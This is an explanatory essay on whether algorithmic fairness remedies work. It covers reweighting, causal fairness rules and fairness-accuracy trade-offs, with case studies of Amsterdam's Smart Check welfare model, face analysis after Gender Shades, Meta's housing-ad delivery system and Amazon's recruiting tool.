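A loss to one group isn't levelling down if it produces a gain for another. For example, if a college has a fixed number of places, admitting more people from one group means admitting fewer from another. Auditors can tell whether a loss is levelling down if developers report each group's results before and after the change, as well as the gap between groups.

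### Unfairness that the training data hide

A remedy can also work on the training data but fail for the people the system is later used on. Suppose a bank had 100 creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, with the same spread of credit scores. It accepted all 100 in group A but was stricter with group B.

| Score | Creditworthy applicants in each group | Accepted in the past, A | Accepted in the past, B |
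|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Medium | 30 | 30 | 8 |
| Low | 20 | 20 | 2 |

The bank now wants to accept 80% of creditworthy people in each group. In group A's repayment records, people with high or medium scores make up 80 of the 100, so the bank accepts both scores. In group B's records, people with high scores alone make up 40 of the 50, so the bank requires a high score. The records show a rate of 80% for both groups, but only half of all the creditworthy applicants in group B have high scores, so the real rates are 80% for group A and 50% for group B.

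A single cut-off that accepted medium scores would have accepted 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, so the attempt to be fair created the disparity. In the bank's records, however, the single cut-off would have appeared to favour group B, by 96% to 80%.

In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) considered data produced by past decision-makers who gave one group less benefit of the doubt. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted to be fair on that data will still disadvantage that group.

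If the bank has kept the applications it refused, it can correct the problem with a different weighting, in which each accepted applicant's weight is the number of applicants of that kind divided by the number accepted. In group B, the weights for creditworthy people would be 1.25 for high scores, 3.75 for medium and 10 for low, which restores the true proportions of 50, 30 and 20. Kamiran and Calders's weights would not do this, because they balance the labels between groups instead of making up for the refused applicants. As with other selective labels, the correction works only if loan officers did not also rely on information missing from the records.

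Kallus and Zhou applied this idea to New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to choose whom police should stop and search for weapons, and adjusted it so that, among people police had already stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the data to match the racial make-up of the city and its police precincts. Among innocent people in this reweighted population, they estimated that the model would target 11% of white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

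Equalising both kinds of error reduced these differences, but the estimates still ranged from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people. All the estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble those they didn't, which is doubtful because the model's inputs included officers' reasons for suspicion. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general point that fairness among people already stopped does not guarantee fairness across the city.

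### When causal rules lead to worse results

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) identified a different problem with rules that block causal paths. The researchers considered a college whose decision-makers all want more graduates and more students from an under-represented group, but disagree about how much each aim matters. They proved that for policies meeting several common causal fairness rules, there is almost always an alternative that every such decision-maker would prefer.

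In a simulated example, a college knows only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect scores. A fairness rule forbids race from affecting admission through this path. With 100,000 applicants, the best policy that obeyed the rule was to ignore the scores and give everyone the same chance of admission.

To see why, suppose applicants with a certain score have the highest chance of admission, say 40%. If race had affected their schooling as it does for the other group, they might have had any of a range of scores. The rule requires their average chance across those scores to be 40% as well. Since no chance is higher than 40%, each of those scores in the other group must also have a 40% chance. The same reasoning applies in the other direction, so everyone must have the same chance.

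A college can easily improve on an admissions lottery. If it has places for a quarter of its applicants, it could admit the quarter of each group most likely to graduate. It would admit as many students from each group as the lottery would, and more of them would graduate. It could then give up a little of that gain to admit more students from the under-represented group, and still have more graduates and more diversity than under the lottery.

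Admitting the top quarter of each group equalises admission rates but breaks the causal rule. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) also cites Nilforoshan and colleagues as showing that equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

"Almost always" here means that exceptions are vanishingly rare among all the mathematically possible populations. The theorem does not establish how large the loss is, so it could be small. The lottery also depends on race affecting applicants' scores in varied ways. If race changed every score by the same amount, the college could obey the rule by setting cut-offs that differed by that amount, but Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such a uniform effect unrealistic. They also found that the weakest causal rule they studied can be compatible with an efficient policy, although not in some common cases, including their admissions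 example.

One reply is that people may have preferences the theorem doesn't cover, because they care about more than results. Someone who believes that unequal schooling should never influence admission, for example, might prefer the lottery even if it produces fewer graduates and less diversity.

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) accept that causal fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension, but they measure the trade-off separately for each path that is blocked. They divide the reduction in the gap between groups by the increase in prediction error, which shows which restrictions lose the most accuracy relative to how much they narrow the gap.

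Suppose an employer predicts job performance in two groups of equal size. Group A averages 10 points more on a test, and each test point adds one point to performance. Members of group A also perform 10 points better for reasons unrelated to the test. Within each group, test scores have a standard deviation of 20.

| Prediction | Gap between groups | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses group and test score | 20 | 0 |
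| Blocks the direct path | 10 | 25 |
| Blocks the direct path and the path through the test | 0 | 500 |
| Compares test scores with the group's own average | 0 | 100 |

Blocking the direct path removes 10 points of the gap at a cost of 25. Also blocking the path through the test removes another 10 points at a further cost of 475. Most of that further cost arises because the employer must ignore the test, which also distinguishes strong from weak applicants within each group.

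Comparing people with their own group's average closes the gap with a much smaller loss, but it treats people with the same test score differently depending on their group. That reintroduces a direct effect, this time in favour of group B. The better policies that Nilforoshan and colleagues describe similarly set a separate cut-off for each group. People who object to causal rules because of the losses they cause therefore have to decide whether they would accept unequal treatment instead.

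A loss of accuracy can also matter in court. Plečko and Bareinboim report that some European Court of Justice rulings have relied on such a loss to justify a claim of business necessity.

### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

Researchers disagree about whether fairness has to reduce accuracy. In theory, a model with a fairness restriction can never beat the best unrestricted model on the measure being maximised. But real models are imperfect, and Cruz and Hardt found that some models trained to be fair were more accurate on new data than ordinary ones, possibly because the fairness methods used more computing power.

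The trade-off between fairness and accuracy also depends on the type of fairness. Plečko and Bareinboim cite research that found negligible trade-offs in practice, and observe that studies finding no trade-off often look at equal error rates or calibration. A perfect predictor would satisfy either standard, so enforcing one may reduce accuracy only slightly when predictions are good. But a perfect predictor would not satisfy a rule that blocks a path through which group membership really affects the outcome.

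In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) question how people measure the loss of public safety that critics such as Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues attribute to common fairness requirements. These critics had argued that courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes. But the data record arrests, not crimes, so a fairer model could be worse at predicting arrests and better at predicting crime.

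Suppose 30% of people in each of two equally large groups reoffend, but police arrest 24% of group B and 12% of group A. A model that knows only people's group predicts arrests most accurately by giving group B a risk of 24% and group A a risk of 12%. Giving everyone a risk of 18% would increase the average squared difference between predicted risks and the groups' arrest rates from 0 to 36 squared percentage points. But it would reduce the average squared difference from their reoffending rates from 180 to 144.

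The answer changes if the groups really reoffend at different rates. If 40% of group B and 20% of group A reoffended, giving everyone a predicted risk of 18% would raise the error in predicting offences from 160 to 244. The arrest figures are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case is true.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used causal methods on the COMPAS data and report that common models worsen the racial bias already in it. They conclude that fairness constraints do not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters in this case, and report equivalent results for mortgage loans. However, they acknowledge that reliable data on who commits crimes does not exist. Without such data, nobody can establish whether fairness constraints make the public less safe. The paper's more cautious claim, that fairness does not necessarily reduce accuracy, is easier to support.

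This argument is compatible with the theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues, in which policies are judged by the results people want rather than by faulty records. In the example where both groups reoffend at 30%, giving everyone a risk of 18% is better than predicting arrests, but giving everyone a risk of 30% would be better still. A fairness constraint can therefore improve a model trained on biased labels but still work much less well than correcting the labels.

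## What happened when remedies were applied to systems in use?

Organisations rarely repair a system in use and publish measurements from before and after. Amsterdam came closest with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city reweighted the training data and got nearly equal results for Western and non-Western nationals in a first test. When it used the model on new applicants, a disparity appeared in the opposite direction.

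### Smart Check's first version

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted an AI system, Smart Check, to take over the first screening so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

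The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use sex, nationality or age, and its developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether a case was worth investigating, a judgment the city admits was open to interpretation.

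As its fairness standard, the city chose the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's standard) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
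| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrong, but the model flagged other applicants so much more often that a larger share of them were wrongly flagged. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch citizens and 60% of the others had the label "worth investigating". With base rates that far apart, an imperfect model could not satisfy every standard at once, as in the COMPAS dispute. One practical advantage of the city's standard is that staff need to check only the people the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, they would also have to find out how many unflagged applicants deserved investigation.

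The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's standard, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

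The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Their mistakes fell more often on women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern, but the model's disparities were larger overall.

### What reweighting changed

The proposed cause was the training data. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud. The city responded with the reweighting method described in the previous section. Among applicants labelled worth investigating, the method gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the rest, it did the reverse.

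After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. This suggests that the link between nationality and label in the training data had produced much of the original disparity. It does not show that the labels were prejudiced, because reweighting would also weaken a link that reflected a real difference. In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20% better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

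Lighthouse Reports found that the city's correction for nationality substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. The false positive rate had already been higher for full-time parents than for other applicants, and that gap also widened. The city had not checked the results for parents. Men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, since the city had corrected only for nationality.

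A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict between measures when it says that narrowing one gap is mathematically guaranteed to widen another.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory group of benefit recipients and their advocates, called on the city to stop the project, arguing that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The city went ahead but removed some variables that the council considered discriminatory, including year of birth, according to the project summary on openresearch.amsterdam. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that balancing the data by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of groups such as women with a migration background.

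### The live pilot

Between April and September 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications (published sources differ on the exact dates). An employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation began, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register.

The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the main result for the city was more investigations, and that applications flagged by the model were barely more likely to deserve one than those flagged by caseworkers.

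The city's account is more favourable. The summary on openresearch.amsterdam says that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' accounts differ on whether the model could be fairly compared with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would have left nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications.

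The excess of flags probably arose because more than half the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If the true rate was 50% in the training data and 7% among new applicants, and the two populations were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to only about a 9% chance that an applicant was worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix with a higher cut-off, although changing the cut-off can also change the disparities.

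The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighted model had treated nationalities almost equally in the earlier test, so something other than the weights must have changed between the two tests. There are at least three possible explanations.

- **The applicants were different.** In the first model's figures, 39.6% of flags on Dutch citizens were wrong, compared with 33.3% for others. If a model with those error rates flagged both groups equally often, it would wrongly flag Dutch citizens 19% more often. A modest change in who applied could therefore have tipped the balance.
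- **The checks were unreliable.** Staff decided which flags were wrong. If they confirmed suspicions about migrants more readily, the records would show too few wrongful flags among migrants. The same fault could explain why caseworkers seemed to make more mistakes about Dutch nationals.
- **It was partly chance.** Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is a difference of about 22%, but one at least this large would arise by luck about 15% of the time even if the model treated the sexes alike.

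The third possibility would fit the city's verdict of "inconclusive", but the percentages are not enough to confirm it or rule it out without the number of wrongful flags in each group.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months of testing but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. In April 2024, the city council agreed to end the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

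Caseworkers resumed screening applications, although the city had found that their mistakes more often affected women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Its entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claims that it treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do.

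The investigation was limited by data protection law, which prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city instead ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. It also could not reproduce the original split between training and test cases, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and considers the results the same in substance.

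Better weights might not have been the right aim. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues for addressing the deeper causes of discrimination instead of adding "some optimization on top". She suggests that for welfare, it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

### Face analysis after Gender Shades

The companies named in *Gender Shades* achieved a much clearer improvement. That study had suggested that unrepresentative training data caused their programs' unequal errors. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested new versions of the three companies' programs on the same photographs of members of parliament, and added programs from two other companies.

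| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three original companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The programs' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not close the gap by making the programs worse for everyone else.

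Megvii's error rate on photographs of darker-skinned women fell from 34.5% to 4.1% when its new version was tested on the same photographs. No new version could have improved that much if the photographs had lacked the information needed to classify them, so missing information can explain only a small part of the original error rate.

It is less certain that the training data was responsible. *The unseen Black faces of AI algorithms* reports that IBM and Microsoft pledged to test their programs and diversify their training data, but a pledge doesn't show what they changed. A new release may also contain a different network or cut-off. The companies also knew which photographs the first audit had used, so they could have tuned their programs to similar ones.

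Amazon and Kairos had error rates for darker-skinned women similar to those the other companies had before the first audit. This suggests that public criticism prompted those companies to improve. But nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's programs in 2017, so the comparison can't show how much they improved without being named in the audit.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's case concerned the delivery of advertisements, where the experiments described earlier had found skewed audiences. The US Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms showed housing advertisements to audiences that differed by sex and estimated race from the users eligible to see them. In a settlement in June 2022, Meta agreed to change the system and pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. It also agreed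 not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to characteristics protected by that act.

Meta's remedy was the Variance Reduction System, which it described in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system compares them with the eligible audience and adjusts further delivery to make the two groups more similar. Meta does not ask users their race, so the system estimates it statistically from surname and place of residence.

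"Variance" here means the difference in makeup between the eligible audience and the audience that saw the advertisement. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 40% of the audience that saw the advertisement, the variance by sex is 10%. The Justice Department required that, by the end of 2023, the variance be no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and by estimated race for 81.0% of them.

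Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, recalculated the variance for each housing advertisement in the first reporting period. It issued its first report in June 2023, and Meta announced the following month that the reviewer had verified compliance with the standards in force at that stage. This is stronger evidence than a company's word, but meeting a compliance target does not show how much the variance changed. Measuring that would require the same figures for advertisements delivered before the system existed.

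The outcome is also weak evidence about why delivery was skewed, because the system corrects the audience whether the skew came from other advertisers' bids or from Meta's predictions of who would respond.

Meta could comply without showing housing advertisements to more people. If 600 men and 400 women see an advertisement whose eligible audience is half women, Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing it to 200 more women or to 200 fewer men. The measure also takes the eligible audience as given, so if an advertiser chooses a mostly white area, the system's target will be a mostly white audience.

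Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job advertisements. The settlement was due to expire in June 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether Meta has kept the system running since then.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon never reached the point of measuring the effect of a repair to its recruiting tool. Its engineers began building the tool in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that by 2015 they had realised it did not treat men and women equally for technical jobs. They had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

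Amazon's engineers made the program neutral to those terms but could not rule out that it would use other proxies for sex. Amazon eventually disbanded the team. Bias may not have been the only reason, since the tool also recommended unsuitable candidates almost at random. Amazon published no figures from before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the disparity came from those terms.

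### The missing measurements

Multi-year records of systems in use are starting to appear. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a public employment agency using five years of decisions and tracks disparities through each stage of recruitment. It notes that independent evaluations of deployed public systems remain scarce. The audit examines how the system behaves, not the effect of a particular remedy, but records like these would allow a before-and-after test if an agency noted when it changed the system and what it changed.

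To identify a cause, an organisation would also need to run the old and new versions on the same new cases. In Amsterdam, this could have shown whether the original model would have favoured the same groups in 2023 as the reweighted one did. Staff would have to check a random sample of unflagged applications to learn whom the model missed, without knowing which version had flagged which applications. A company that plans to change both its data and its model could release the changes one at a time, or at least test each separately before release. It should also publish the number of people behind each percentage. For Smart Check, a table of wrongful flags by group would let readers calculate how likely the reversal was to be due to chance.
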